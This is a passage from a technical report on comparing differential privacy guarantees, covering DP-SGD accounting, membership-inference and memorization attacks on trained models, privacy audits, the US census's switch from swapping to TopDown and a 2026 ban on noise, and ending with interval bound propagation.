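The cautious rule stays within the original limit on the true positive rate at lower false positive rates than the laxer rule does. For ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, the original limit is 2.7%. The cautious rule gives 1.7% and the laxer one 2.3%, so both are stricter than the original. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the original limit is 2.7 in 100,000. The cautious rule is still within it at 2.4, but the laxer rule exceeds it at 4.2. Attacks with such low false positive rates might matter for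 some data, such as a register of HIV patients, where exposing even a few people does serious harm.

### A proof about a slightly different program

All these numbers apply to the algorithm in the proof, which may not be the one that ran. Abadi and colleagues assumed that each step picks examples independently, but noted that in practice programs shuffle the data and split it into groups because this is faster.

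The division in step 4 can also cause trouble. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, point out that the usual proof covers the noisy sum but not the division. Dividing by a number fixed in advance is harmless post-processing. But many programs divide by the actual batch size, or by an expected size calculated from the dataset's size, and both can depend on whether a particular person's record is included.

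Suppose a step uses every record, so it uses 100 without the target's record and 101 with it. Dividing by the number of records makes the noise in each weight about 1% smaller if the target is present. An attacker can learn almost nothing about this difference from one weight, but with a million weights can estimate the spread of the noise to within about 0.07%. Wang and colleagues prove that the leak grows with the number of weights. In one of their cases, an attacker who misses half the members has a false positive rate below 20%, although the usual proof puts it above 40%. They also attacked four published implementations on small datasets and found leaks beyond the usual limits.

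Here a smaller ε can be worse than a loose bound, because the stated limit may be false for the program that ran. Two runs of the same program may share the error, but its size depends on the batch and the network, so it may not cancel when the runs are compared.

### Which comparisons are theorems

If a developer raises σ, lowers q or runs fewer steps, and changes nothing else, the new run is provably at least as private against every attacker in the worst case that the proof covers. Dominance in a single step carries over to any number of steps. The comparison is harder when a developer changes several settings at once and adjusts the noise to restore the same ε, as developers usually do when tuning for accuracy.

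For such runs, a full ordering is a theorem only if the trade-off curves don't cross. When they do cross, the Δ-divergence gives a proved limit on the regret, and a ranking by μ is correct to within the regret of the run with the larger μ. These results require the accountant to have analysed the program that actually ran, and the same definition of a changed record for both runs. (Adding or removing a record changes the clipped sum by at most C, but replacing one can change it by 2C.)

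The rest is convention, including δ = 10⁻⁵, the false positive rate at which to compare, the 1% threshold for regret and the rule that μ should be a fifth of ε. Some of these conventions are sensible, and for exactly Gaussian methods, ranking by ε at a shared δ gives the same order as ranking by μ. But when two DP-SGD runs both report ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, that is no evidence that they are equally private. A developer who has the accountant's output can check whether they are in seconds by plotting both curves.

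## What attacks find when the privacy budget is large

A budget of ε = 8 guarantees little against the best possible attacker, but developers use such budgets because real attackers seem to do much worse than the proofs allow. They might also hope that budgets roughly rank models by how much they leak in practice, with a model at ε = 8 leaking less than one at ε = 16. Researchers can test this by attacking trained models. A successful attack gives a lower bound on a model's leakage, which can be compared with the upper bound from the privacy proof.

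### A proved limit of 100% and a measured leak of 10%

Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, trained logistic regression models and small neural networks on 10,000 records, with privacy budgets from 0.01 to 1,000. One of their datasets was CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes. The attacker tried to distinguish the training records from 10,000 others. They measured leakage as the attacker's true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right.

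The proved limit they used, e^ε − 1, reaches 1 at ε = 0.69, so it rules out nothing at larger budgets. A sharper formula, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), stays below 1 but is already 0.9999 at ε = 10. Yet the highest leakage they measured on CIFAR-100 at ε = 1,000 was about 0.10 for logistic regression and 0.40 for the neural network.

Noise made little difference to the attack on logistic regression. When the attacker identified a record as training data, he was right 55% of the time at ε = 1,000 and 56% of the time when the model was trained without noise. The neural network was more vulnerable because, without noise, it classified all its training photographs correctly but only 17% of new ones. Noise made the attack on this network less effective. The attacker found 7,716 of the 10,000 training records in the model without noise, and 94% of the records he picked were correct. When he attacked five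 noisy models and kept only the records he had picked every time, he found 2,386, and 82% of his picks were correct.

Leakage generally rose with the budget under a given accounting method, but the same budget could produce very different leakage under different methods. At ε = 1,000, leakage from one attack on the neural network was 0.034 under accounting that adds up the budgets of all the steps, and 0.277 under a tighter analysis. The tighter analysis allows less noise for the same ε, so the model leaks more. For logistic regression, a budget of 10 under the tighter analysis gave about the same accuracy and leakage as a budget of 500 under simple addition.

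Jayaraman and Evans concluded that, for complex tasks, any privacy budget large enough to produce a useful model was too large to give a meaningful guarantee. They also warned that their attacks showed only a lower limit on leakage and that attacks would improve.

### Attackers who don't know the other records

Real attackers may do badly because they know less than the proofs assume. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients with a certain disease, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2. An attacker who knows every other patient's diagnosis can subtract the known cases from the published count, and will be right about the remaining patient 99.4% of the time. If he instead knows only that each of 100 other patients has a 50% chance of having the disease, he will be right only about 54% of the time, because the number of cases among those 100 typically varies by about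 5 either way, while the remaining patient changes the count by at most 1.

Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, turn this idea into a definition, *practical membership privacy*. The attacker knows a list of 2n candidates, and the database D is a random half of them. A method M has practical membership privacy with parameter ε̃ for this list if, for every candidate x and every set S of outputs,

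e^(−ε̃) · Pr[M(D) ∈ S | x ∉ D] ≤ Pr[M(D) ∈ S | x ∈ D] ≤ e^ε̃ · Pr[M(D) ∈ S | x ∉ D].

The probabilities cover both the method's noise and the random choice of the other records. Ordinary differential privacy requires a similar inequality for every pair of neighbouring databases, however unusual. Lowy and colleagues prove that such an attacker is right about any candidate with probability at most 1/(1 + e^(−ε̃)). They also prove that ε̃ is never larger than the ordinary ε, and it can be much smaller. If a method has ε = 7.5 and ε̃ = 0.1, the upper limit on the attacker's probability of being right is 52.5% using ε̃, compared with 99.9% using ε.

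In one small simulation, a method with ε ≈ 28.5 had ε̃ ≈ 2.14, which limits the attacker's success to 89%. Most of the reduction came from the data, which were much easier to protect than the worst case. In another, with two extreme outliers among 12 candidates, a method with ε = 10 had ε̃ ≈ 0.12, which limits the attacker's success to 53%. Most of that reduction came from the attacker's uncertainty.

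These guarantees hold, but only against attackers who fit the definition. An attacker's uncertainty can also disappear. If the patient leaves and the hospital publishes a new count with the same amount of noise, an attacker can subtract one count from the other and be right about her 96% of the time, provided nobody else's record has changed. A reader could not infer this from the earlier limit of 54%. Lowy and colleagues acknowledge that their definition lacks the ordinary rule for adding up budgets over several releases, and don't recommend it as a substitute for differential privacy.

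Ranking methods by ε is generally not justified either. The ratio of ε̃ to ε depended on the data and the task, and as the number of dimensions grew, the ratio fell in one simulation and rose in another. A method with the smaller ε could therefore have the larger ε̃. The ranking is justified when one method's output is just a noisier version of the other's, because that comparison holds regardless of how much the attacker knows.

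Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, who consider large budgets meaningless, attribute whatever protection remains to the noise. They complain that most organizations with such budgets call their data "DP-protected" without checking how much protection the noise gives. Jayaraman and Evans also say the practical value of these methods comes from the noise's effect on realistic attackers. Lowy and colleagues agree that a large ε proves little against a worst-case attacker, so the remaining disagreement is over whether an organization can be confident enough about what its attackers don't know. A hospital that publishes one table might be, but a company that collects data from the same people every day has much less reason to be.

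### A total budget of 18 that stopped an attack

Apple collects data of this kind with a method called Count Mean Sketch, which adds noise on the user's device before the data reaches Apple. In the version for websites, the device picks a site the user has visited and turns it into a string of 1,024 bits, all 0 except a single 1 whose position depends on the site. It then flips each bit with probability 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)) and sends the result once a day. At Apple's setting of ε = 8, it flips 1.8% of the bits. At ε = 0.1, it would flip 48.8%, making the result almost pure noise.

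Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues (2022), in *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy*, simulated an attacker who combines many reports from one user to guess which of five groups of news sites, grouped by political leaning, the user visits most. The table gives the attacker's average precision as he becomes more selective about which users to guess for. Random guessing scores 0.20. The number in brackets is the total privacy budget, summed over the user's reports.

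| ε per report | 7 reports | 30 reports | 90 reports | 180 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 (0.7) | 0.20 (3) | 0.20 (9) | 0.20 (18) |
| 1 | 0.23 (7) | 0.29 (30) | 0.36 (90) | 0.40 (180) |
| 4 | 0.40 (28) | 0.63 (120) | 0.81 (360) | 0.88 (720) |
| 8 | 0.72 (56) | 0.90 (240) | 0.96 (720) | 0.97 (1,440) |

A total budget of 18 allows one person's data to multiply a probability by 66 million, yet the attacker did no better than chance. The attacker did slightly better than chance with a total of 7, scored 0.72 with a total of 56, and scored only 0.40 with a total of 180. The total budget is therefore a poor guide to how well this attack works.

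Simple addition causes part of the problem because it exaggerates the effect of many weak reports. Tighter accounting at δ = 10⁻⁵ reduces the total of 18 to about 6 or less and hardly changes the total of 7, which puts these two in the right order. But it reduces the total of 180 only to about 80, which is still larger than 56.

Comparisons within a single row or column are safer, because the best attack can never do worse when ε or the number of reports rises and nothing else changes. Anyone can turn a report with ε = 8 into one with ε = 1 by flipping more bits, and an attacker with 180 reports can ignore all but seven.

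The score of 0.20 at a total budget of 18 comes from one attack and doesn't limit what others could do. An attacker who wants to know only whether a user reported site A every day or site B every day could be right 68% of the time from the same 180 reports at ε = 0.1. Extra knowledge can also make an attack much more successful at the same budget. Gadotti and colleagues had an attacker guess a user's preferred emoji skin tone from 180 reports at Apple's setting of ε = 4. The attacker scored 0.40 when he knew nothing about which emojis are popular and 0.88 when he had an estimate of their popularity.

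Apple says it removes the identifiers that would link a user's reports, which would block the attack. Gadotti and colleagues reply that users then have to trust Apple, and adding noise on the device was supposed to make that trust unnecessary. The setting that stopped the attack, ε = 0.1, would be useless to Apple because, even with 100 million reports, its estimate of a site's popularity would be wrong by about 1,850% on average, compared with 19% at ε = 8.

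### Language models with the same budget

In Apple's method, the budget and the number of reports determine the noise, but DP-SGD, the usual way of training private models, has more settings. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how much these settings matter. They trained language models with budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and varied the batch size, number of steps and learning rate, adjusting the noise to keep the budget fixed.

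| Model | Private training data | Configurations | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 33,508 Enron emails | 23 | Phone numbers and other contact details |
| GPT-2 large | The same emails | 15 | The same |
| Llama-2 7b and 13b | Questions and answers about 180 invented authors | 60 per setting | The genre each author writes in |

They used two leakage scores for the emails. The first is the length of a secret divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it, so a 20-token secret that takes at least a 5-token prompt scores 4. The second is the share of secrets that the model completes word for word when given the first part. For the invented authors, the score is the share whose genre appears in the model's answer when someone asks for it. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best model's improvement on test data, because a model that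 has learned nothing can't leak anything.

With a budget of ε = 8 and data enlarged fourfold with paraphrases, some versions of Llama-2 7b gave the right genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others revealed little about them. Results varied much less between random seeds than between configurations. Average leakage rose with the budget, so ε had some predictive value, but the spread between configurations rose too. The spread was also wider for larger models and larger datasets.

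These results don't contradict the privacy proofs, because the budget covers a single record and several records may give the same author's genre. If five records mention it, paraphrasing turns them into 20, and the guarantee for all 20 together has an ε of 160. Hu and colleagues also point out that differential privacy limits how well an attacker can tell whether a record was in the data, which is different from limiting the memorization of secrets.

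Crossing privacy profiles, which make some runs with the same budget less private than others, may explain part of the spread. They can't explain the effect of the learning rate, which was the largest of the three. The learning rate doesn't enter the privacy accounting, because using a noisy gradient to adjust the weights is post-processing, so two runs that differ only in learning rate have the same proved privacy profile. But with a learning rate of almost zero, the model would hardly change and would reveal almost nothing. The proof assumes that the attacker sees every noisy gradient, but here the attacker sees only the finished model.

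### Why one tested model doesn't certify a stricter budget

These results are a problem for anyone who wants to set a maximum budget by testing. For a count with Gaussian noise, a smaller ε at the same δ always means more noise, so if a regulator has tested a count with ε = 8 and found the risk acceptable, every count of the same kind with a smaller ε is acceptable too.

With DP-SGD, models trained with the same ε can leak different amounts. Suppose a regulator tests one language model with ε = 8, finds that it reveals 10% of the secrets in its training data, and sets 8 as the limit. A developer then complies by training a model with ε = 4, but uses a higher learning rate and more steps, and this model reveals 40%.

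To find a safe limit, the regulator would have to test many configurations at each budget and judge the budget by the one that leaks most. Hu and colleagues note that a proved upper limit on the leakage score would also work, but most such scores don't have one.

Developers are also likely to choose configurations that leak more, because the usual advice for improving accuracy at a fixed privacy budget is to use larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates. Hu and colleagues found that each of these increased leakage. To reduce it, they suggest using larger batches and fewer steps when the total number of examples processed is fixed, and a lower learning rate when the product of that total and the learning rate is fixed. A selection procedure based on these rules chose models that leaked less than the most accurate model, without measuring leakage.

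Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, got a more reassuring result. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data of four small language models, repeating each between 1 and 50 times. Without privacy protection, two of the models revealed at least half of the secrets that appeared 10 times, and a third model revealed at least half of those that appeared 50 times. With ε = 5, none of the four models revealed any secret, even those repeated 50 times, for which the guarantee covering all the copies together weakens to ε = 250.

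Since the attacks recovered nothing at ε = 5, they can't show whether a smaller budget would protect the secrets better. Noor and colleagues planted 80 secrets, each repeated 50 times, and recovered none of them. At 95% confidence, the same attack could still recover up to 3.7% of similar secrets. They also used only one training configuration for each model, with a learning rate of 0.00001. Given what Hu and colleagues found, another configuration with the same budget might leak more.

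### Audits that put a lower limit on ε

A privacy audit turns the results of an attack into a lower limit on ε. In the procedure Wang and colleagues describe, the auditor chooses two databases that differ in one record, runs the method many times on each, and measures how often an attacker can tell which database was used. If the attacker's true positive rate is t and false positive rate is f, then ε must be at least ln((t − δ)/f). Suppose the attacker is right in 600 of 1,000 runs with the record and wrong in 20 of 1,000 runs without it. The formula gives 3.4, or about 2.9 after allowing for chance at 95% confidence. A developer's claim that ε = 2 would then almost certainly be false, and if the developer claimed 8, the true value would probably be between 2.9 and 8.

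Lower bounds on ε can also justify a comparison between models. If an audit shows that one model's ε is at least 6, and a proof shows that another's is at most 4 at the same δ, then the second model has the smaller true ε at that δ. This holds even if the proven upper bounds for both models are loose.

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that, for a broad range of attackers, audits find a lower bound on ε within about 30% of the proved value. Researchers first got this close by letting the attacker control the gradients of one record. When the bound is that tight, a run with a proved ε of 16 has a true ε of at least 11.2, so it is less private in the worst case than a run with a proved ε of 8. For proved values of 8 and 10, the ranges overlap, so either run could be more private. Much of the gap that Jayaraman and Evans found therefore probably comes from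 weak attacks and ordinary data, and less of it from loose proofs.

Some published audits overstate their lower limits. The attacker guesses only when his confidence passes a threshold, and auditors have often tried many thresholds and kept the one that gave the highest limit, without correcting for that choice. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) recalculated the results of one nearly tight audit of CIFAR-10 models. The best valid lower limit was 74% smaller than the published one when the proved ε was 1, and 12% smaller when it was 10.

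Training a model thousands of times takes a lot of computation, so some auditors plant many test records in a single run and guess which ones the program used. Earlier methods reduced the evidence about each record to a yes or a no. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) keep the full numerical signals, whose sum is approximately Gaussian, and this raises the lower limit on privacy loss they can get from the same run. Their auditor has to see inside the training process, which an outside customer usually can't do.

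Even a valid audit may not identify the model that reveals the most secrets. Hu and colleagues audited their own language models by comparing losses on planted records with losses on records left out of training. The resulting lower limits on ε differed between configurations with the same budget, but their correlation with the leakage scores was only −0.13. The limits were more strongly related to the models' test performance. Hu and colleagues can't tell whether the audit was too weak to find each model's true ε or the true ε has little to do with how many secrets a model repeats.

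## The US census and the advice given to agencies

The US Census Bureau must by law keep people's answers confidential, but it also publishes detailed counts for millions of small areas. From 1990 to 2010 it protected the census mainly by *data swapping*. For 2020 it replaced swapping with an algorithm called TopDown, designed to satisfy a form of differential privacy. Researchers have since calculated a privacy budget of about 19 for a method closely related to the one used in 2010, while the budget for the 2020 census is about 127. Comparing these numbers directly would imply that the Bureau weakened privacy, although it gave up swapping because it considered the protection too weak.

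### Moving households and inventing records

The Bureau has never published the full details of swapping, but officials have described the outline. A program picked a small share of households, favouring those that stood out in their neighbourhood, and exchanged each one's location with that of another household with the same number of adults and children. Suppose the only Asian family on a block, two parents and a child, is swapped with a white family of the same size a few miles away. The tables for the first block now show one more white family and no Asian one, but its numbers of adults, children and households are still exactly right, as are all the totals for the larger area that contains both homes.

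*A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2026) applies a version of swapping to the 1940 census records of Massachusetts, which are now public. It uses a swap rate of 50%, far above the 2–4% that the Bureau reportedly used in 2010. On Nantucket, the number of owner-occupied homes fell from 593 to 471 and the number of rented homes rose from 432 to 554. The swapping didn't change the island's total of 1,025 homes or the number of owner-occupied homes in the state.

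TopDown works on counts instead of households. It first adds random noise, close to Gaussian, to a long list of counts for the nation and for every state, county and smaller area down to the block. Some of the noisy counts are negative and many don't add up, so a second stage searches for a set of invented records that matches them as closely as possible while meeting a list of constraints. The Bureau makes its tables from these invented records. The Asian family's record influenced the counts but doesn't appear anywhere in the new file.

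The constraints include three kinds of totals that the Bureau publishes exactly: the population of each state, the number of housing units in each block, and the number of occupied group quarters of each type (such as prisons and nursing homes) in each block. The Constitution requires the state populations, and the Bureau chose the other two for practical reasons.

### Why the Bureau changed methods

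The Bureau replaced swapping partly because it had no mathematical guarantee, only the intuitive argument that nobody could be sure a given household was where the tables put it. Swapping also depended on secrecy, whereas the Bureau could publish TopDown's code without weakening its guarantee. The other reason was an attack that the Bureau had carried out on its own 2010 tables.

*Census TopDown* (Cohen, Duchin and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the first step of such an attack with a block in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. One table lists a single resident who is both white and Asian, and another lists a single such resident of voting age, so no child there is both white and Asian. With enough tables, an attacker can rebuild many of the individual records behind them. The attacker then matches the rebuilt records to an outside list of names and addresses and learns details missing from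 the list, such as a person's race.

Bailie and colleagues report that, in the Bureau's test, such an attack got race and ethnicity right 95% of the time for about 3.4 million especially exposed people, or about 1% of the population. The attack rebuilt the swapped records, not the originals, but the two files were much alike because swapping had moved few households. Unlike the Bureau, a real attacker wouldn't have the confidential data needed to tell which 3.4 million people he was right about.

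These figures were evidence against the 2010 method, but they don't follow from any privacy budget. Differential privacy doesn't limit how much an attacker can work out in total, since they may guess someone's race correctly just from knowing the neighbourhood.

### The official budgets for 2020

The Bureau does its accounting in a number called ρ (rho), which belongs to a variant named zero-concentrated differential privacy. Its advantage is that the values for separate releases simply add up. The Bureau converts the result to an ordinary privacy budget with the formula

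ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)),

and sets δ at 10⁻¹⁰. The table uses the values of ρ that Bailie and colleagues collected.

| Data product | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Redistricting file, counts of people | 2.56 | 17.9 |
| Redistricting file, counts of households | 0.07 | 2.7 |
| Demographic and housing file, counts of people | 4.96 | 26.3 |
| Demographic and housing file, counts of households | 7.70 | 34.3 |
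| Detailed file A (people) | 19.78 | 62.5 |
| Detailed file B (households) | 17.79 | 58.3 |
| Supplemental file | 2.52 | 17.7 |
| All of these together | 55.37 | 126.8 |

TopDown produced the redistricting file and the demographic and housing file, and related algorithms produced the rest. The total leaves out other releases that draw on the 2020 census, such as the yearly population estimates, so the true total is higher.

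A budget of 126.8 is vacuous as a worst-case guarantee, since it allows one person's record to multiply a probability by about 10⁵⁵. If all the noise were Gaussian, the total budget would correspond to μ ≈ 10.5, and the best possible attacker would almost never be wrong. But that attacker is assumed to know every other record in the country and to be choosing between two complete versions of one person's record. The budgets for a single characteristic, such as race, are much smaller.

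### A privacy budget for swapping

Neither method satisfies differential privacy as the report has defined it so far, because both publish some totals exactly. If one person's record changes from Ohio to Texas, the published populations of both states change. The probability of publishing the old totals drops from 1 to 0, which no finite ε allows.

Bailie and colleagues get around this by comparing only databases that agree on the unchanged totals, which they call *invariants*. Write d(x, x′) for the number of records that differ between databases x and x′. A method M then has budget ε if, for every two databases with the same unchanged totals and every set S of possible outputs,

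Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε · d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

They proved that a version of swapping satisfies this condition. It picks each household independently with probability p, the swap rate, and shuffles the locations of the picked households within each group that matches on chosen characteristics, such as state and household size. If the largest group contains b households, then

ε = ln(b + 1) + ln((1 − p)/p),

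except at swap rates very close to 100%, where another formula applies. Roughly speaking, a household stays where it is with probability 1 − p and moves to any particular one of the b other locations with probability p/b. The true location is therefore about b(1 − p)/p times as likely as any one alternative, and ε is the logarithm of that ratio.

In the Massachusetts example, the largest group is the 264,331 two-person households. A swap rate of 1% gives ε = 17.1 and a rate of 50% gives ε = 12.5. This comparison is sound because both rates leave the same totals unchanged.

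For the 2010 census, Bailie and colleagues used a largest group size of 3.65 million households and the reported swap rates of 2% and 4%, which give budgets of 19.0 and 18.3. The real procedure also matched households on their number of adults, which would make the groups smaller and the budget somewhat lower. More seriously, the real procedure differed slightly from the algorithm in the proof, and some of its known details prevent it from having any finite ε of this kind. The estimates therefore apply to a method closely related to the one used in 2010.

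### Why 19 is not better than 127

The unchanged totals make the largest difference. The next table shows the budgets Bailie and colleagues calculated for different ways of swapping the 2020 census.

| Households move between | Within the same | Largest group | ε at 5% swap rate | ε at 50% swap rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counties | State | 13,475,623 | 19.4 | 16.4 |
| Tracts | County | 3,420,628 | 18.0 | 15.1 |
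| Blocks | Block group | 6,204 | 11.7 | 8.7 |
| Blocks | Block group, same household size | 4,549 | 11.4 | 8.4 |

Moving one household in 20 a few streets away is far more private, as measured by ε, than moving half of all households to anywhere in their state. The local version has a smaller ε because it publishes many more exact totals. If households only move within their block group, every table about that block group is exactly right, even one showing that it has a single Asian family with one child. ε doesn't account for what these totals reveal, because the definition only compares databases with the same totals. In the extreme case, an agency could declare the entire census an unchanged total, publish all of it and report ε = 0.

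The methods also differ in their *protected unit*, the thing whose record changes when d(x, x′) = 1. Swapping protects a household, while the total 2020 budget is stated for a single person. A guarantee for a whole household is stronger at the same ε, so this difference favours swapping. The 2020 budget would be substantially larger if the Bureau restated it for households.

Even these units don't correspond exactly to real people and households. When a household doesn't answer, the Bureau may fill the gap by copying another household's record. If it copies someone's record once, that person has two records in the file, and Bailie and colleagues calculate that their 2020 budget is at least 364 instead of 127. The same problem affects swapping.

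The guarantee also depends on the choice of *neighbouring databases*, the closest pairs it compares. Ordinarily these differ in one record. Swapping leaves certain totals unchanged, and changing one household's location or characteristics always alters at least one of them, so two databases with the same totals cannot differ in just one household. The closest pairs differ in two households that have traded places, so the limit on the probability ratio is e^(2ε), which for the 2010 estimate is e³⁸ instead of e¹⁹.

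Swapping also has a δ of zero, and its budget covers every table the Bureau could ever make from the swapped file, whereas each new release from the 2020 data adds to TopDown's total budget. On paper, swapping has the smaller budget, the larger protected unit, the stricter δ and the wider coverage. TopDown's only advantage is that it keeps far fewer totals exact, and no theorem converts this into units of ε. TopDown's exact totals aren't a subset of swapping's, because swapping need not preserve the group-quarters counts that TopDown keeps. If they were, keeping the smaller set would be at least as safe, all else equal, but the theory still wouldn't show how much safer.

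Testing both methods against the same attack gives a more useful comparison. In the Bureau's later experiments, swapping half of all households protected against reconstruction about as well as TopDown did at its 2020 settings. The Bureau reportedly swapped only 2–4% of households in 2010, so the 2020 census was probably better protected against this kind of attack, despite its larger privacy budget. The methods could rank differently under other attacks.

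### How the errors differ

The budgets are also a poor guide to accuracy. In *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census*, Ballesteros, Dwork and colleagues (2025) pieced together a swapping program from official publications, court documents and conversations with Bureau employees. They ran it at swap rates of 2% and 10% on artificial household records for five states, built to match the published 2010 tables. They compared it with ToyDown, Cohen and colleagues' simplified version of TopDown, and set ToyDown's noise so that block counts varied about as much as they do under TopDown.

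In Alabama's counties, swapping generally caused larger errors than ToyDown in the number of people of each race. Swapping's errors were largest for the largest racial groups, while ToyDown's were about the same size for every group. Relative to group size, however, 2% swapping caused smaller errors than ToyDown, and 10% swapping caused similar ones. Both ToyDown and 10% swapping caused the largest relative errors for small groups.

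At realistic swap rates, block counts varied less from run to run with swapping than with TopDown. In some states, no swap rate seemed to produce as much variation as TopDown. Less variation means less noise for an attacker to overcome, which fits the Bureau's view that swapping, the old method, protected people less. It doesn't prove that view, because protection also depends on where the noise falls.

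Swapping unexpectedly made the average tract look slightly more racially mixed. It targets households that are unusual for their neighbourhood, so it might be expected to make each neighbourhood look more uniform. But many households stand out because of their size or their particular combination of races, and white people, who are 69% of Alabama's population, still made up 39% of those the program targeted at the 10% rate. The program often moved them to places where they added to the racial mix.

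Swapping and differential privacy can also bias the same statistic in opposite directions. Ballesteros and colleagues found this in the regressions that experts use in Voting Rights Act lawsuits to estimate how each racial group voted from each precinct's results and racial make-up. An analyst who treats the 2010 and 2020 tables as equally noisy versions of the true counts could therefore mistake the change of method for a change in how people vote. For TopDown, Cohen and colleagues found that the bias almost disappears when analysts leave out tiny precincts or weight each precinct by its number of votes.

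These results depend on how well the program imitates the Bureau's secret one. The artificial records also come from tables that the Bureau had already swapped, so the experiment measures the effect of swapping a second time.

### Guidance on comparing guarantees

NIST published the final version of SP 800-226, its guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees, in March 2025. It asks agencies to look well beyond ε and arranges the things to check in a pyramid, where each level depends on those below it. The top covers the privacy budget and the protected unit. The middle covers factors that can undermine the guarantee, such as flaws in the algorithm, and the bottom covers underlying conditions, such as data security and the way an organization collects the data. NIST also identifies common mistakes in putting the mathematics into practice, which it calls "privacy hazards".

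The protected unit should be reported with the privacy budget, ε, because ε means little without it. Suppose one messaging service advertises a budget of 1 per message and another advertises a budget of 10 for everything a user sends in a day. For someone who sends 50 messages a day, the first service's budget adds up to 50, so its guarantee is weaker than the second's even though its advertised number is smaller.

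*Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2026) lists several ways to lower ε, the privacy budget, without adding noise, and warns that companies may use them for "privacy theatrics". A company can choose a smaller protected unit, leave more totals unchanged, or narrow the data that the guarantee covers. For example, a company that trains a language model on public web pages and then fine-tunes it on customers' emails may apply the guarantee only to the emails, so people whose details were on the web pages get no protection. Some of these choices are unavoidable, and none is dishonest if the company states it openly, but it is a problem if the company publishes only the budget.

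Because any finite ε earns the label "differentially private", an organization with a large budget can appear to protect privacy simply by publishing only the label. People outside the field probably take it to mean that a product has passed a test, and the vendor in NIST's example encourages this by promising that nobody can be re-identified. Bailie and colleagues count more than 200 versions of the definition. If their swapping algorithm used the 2010 groups and a swap rate of one household in a million, it would move about a hundred households in the entire country. It would still satisfy differential privacy, subject to the totals it leaves unchanged, with ε ≈ 29, less than a quarter of the official total ε for 2020.

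The label can also mislead in the other direction. Ballesteros and colleagues observe that before 2020 most users treated census tables as exact, although the Bureau had been altering them for decades. The announcement of differential privacy made the noise impossible to ignore. Some of the alarm about accuracy probably came from comparing TopDown with earlier tables that people wrongly assumed were exact.

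European statistical offices have mostly kept to traditional methods. For the 2021 census, Britain's Office for National Statistics swapped selected households, then used the *cell key method* to make small random changes to the cells of the published tables. This method changes the same count in the same way wherever it appears. A centre of excellence set up by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, recommends combining the two methods for EU censuses. Researchers have analysed the cell key method by itself as a form of differential privacy. Bailie and colleagues think the combination might have a stronger guarantee than either method alone, but nobody has yet worked out what that guarantee would be.

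### The 2026 ban on noise

The United States has since moved away from both of its methods. On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) prohibited "noise infusion" in all statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order gives preference to *coarsening*, which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding counts or grouping ages into ranges. It allows *suppression*, or withholding figures, only as a last resort.

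The order defines noise infusion as adding random values to a dataset and doesn't mention swapping, which moves records without adding anything. But in *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the Census Bureau interprets the ban as covering swapping and synthetic data as well as differential privacy. The 2030 census therefore can't use the 2010 method or the 2020 one unless the policy changes. The policy doesn't affect tables the Bureau has already published.

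The Bureau calls the order a positive shift that puts accuracy first, but acknowledges that it may have to publish less about small areas and small groups, where the risk of exposure is highest. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that the lost data could include key statistics used to draw electoral districts. Johnson and Bowen object in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves privacy protection back towards the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau itself has called insufficient. The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) reports complaints that the department skipped the public and expert review that usually precedes such a change.

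Comparing values of the privacy budget, ε, can't settle this dispute. Suppose the Bureau rounds every count to the nearest ten. If one more person turns a count of 14 into 15, the published figure always jumps from 10 to 20, so ε is infinite under the ordinary definition. If the analysis holds the rounded figures fixed, as the analysis of swapping does with exact totals, ε is zero. Both values are mathematically correct, and neither would change if the Bureau rounded to the nearest thousand, which would reveal much less.

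Someone will have to attack coarsened tables to compare them with the 2010 and 2020 methods. The Bureau plans to release a demonstration product for the 2030 census in mid-2027, which outside researchers will be able to attack.

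## Certified accuracy from bound propagation

An attack on the coarsened census tables gives only a lower bound on the risk. Researchers who attack an image classifier can also get an upper bound by measuring its certified accuracy, the share of the same images on which it provably withstands every attack of a given size. The simplest way to find these proofs is *interval bound propagation* (IBP), which calculates the range of values that each neuron could take.

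### A network with two neurons

Suppose a tiny network looks at two numbers, x₁ and x₂, to decide whether a picture shows a stop sign. It has two neurons,

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

and it answers "stop sign" if the score 3.5 − a − b is positive. For one picture of a stop sign, x₁ and x₂ are both 0, so the score is 3.5 and the answer is right. An attacker can move each number by up to 1 in either direction. IBP goes through the network layer by layer.

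1. x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1.
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ and the difference x₁ − x₂ therefore each lie between −2 and 2.
3. Negative values become 0, so a and b each lie between 0 and 2.
4. The score lies between 3.5 − 2 − 2 = −0.5 and 3.5.

The range includes negative scores, so IBP gives no certificate, even though no attack can succeed. Neuron a reaches 2 only if x₂ is 1, and neuron b reaches 2 only if x₂ is −1, so a + b never exceeds 2 and the score never falls below 1.5. IBP misses this because it bounds each neuron separately, without tracking that both depend on x₂.

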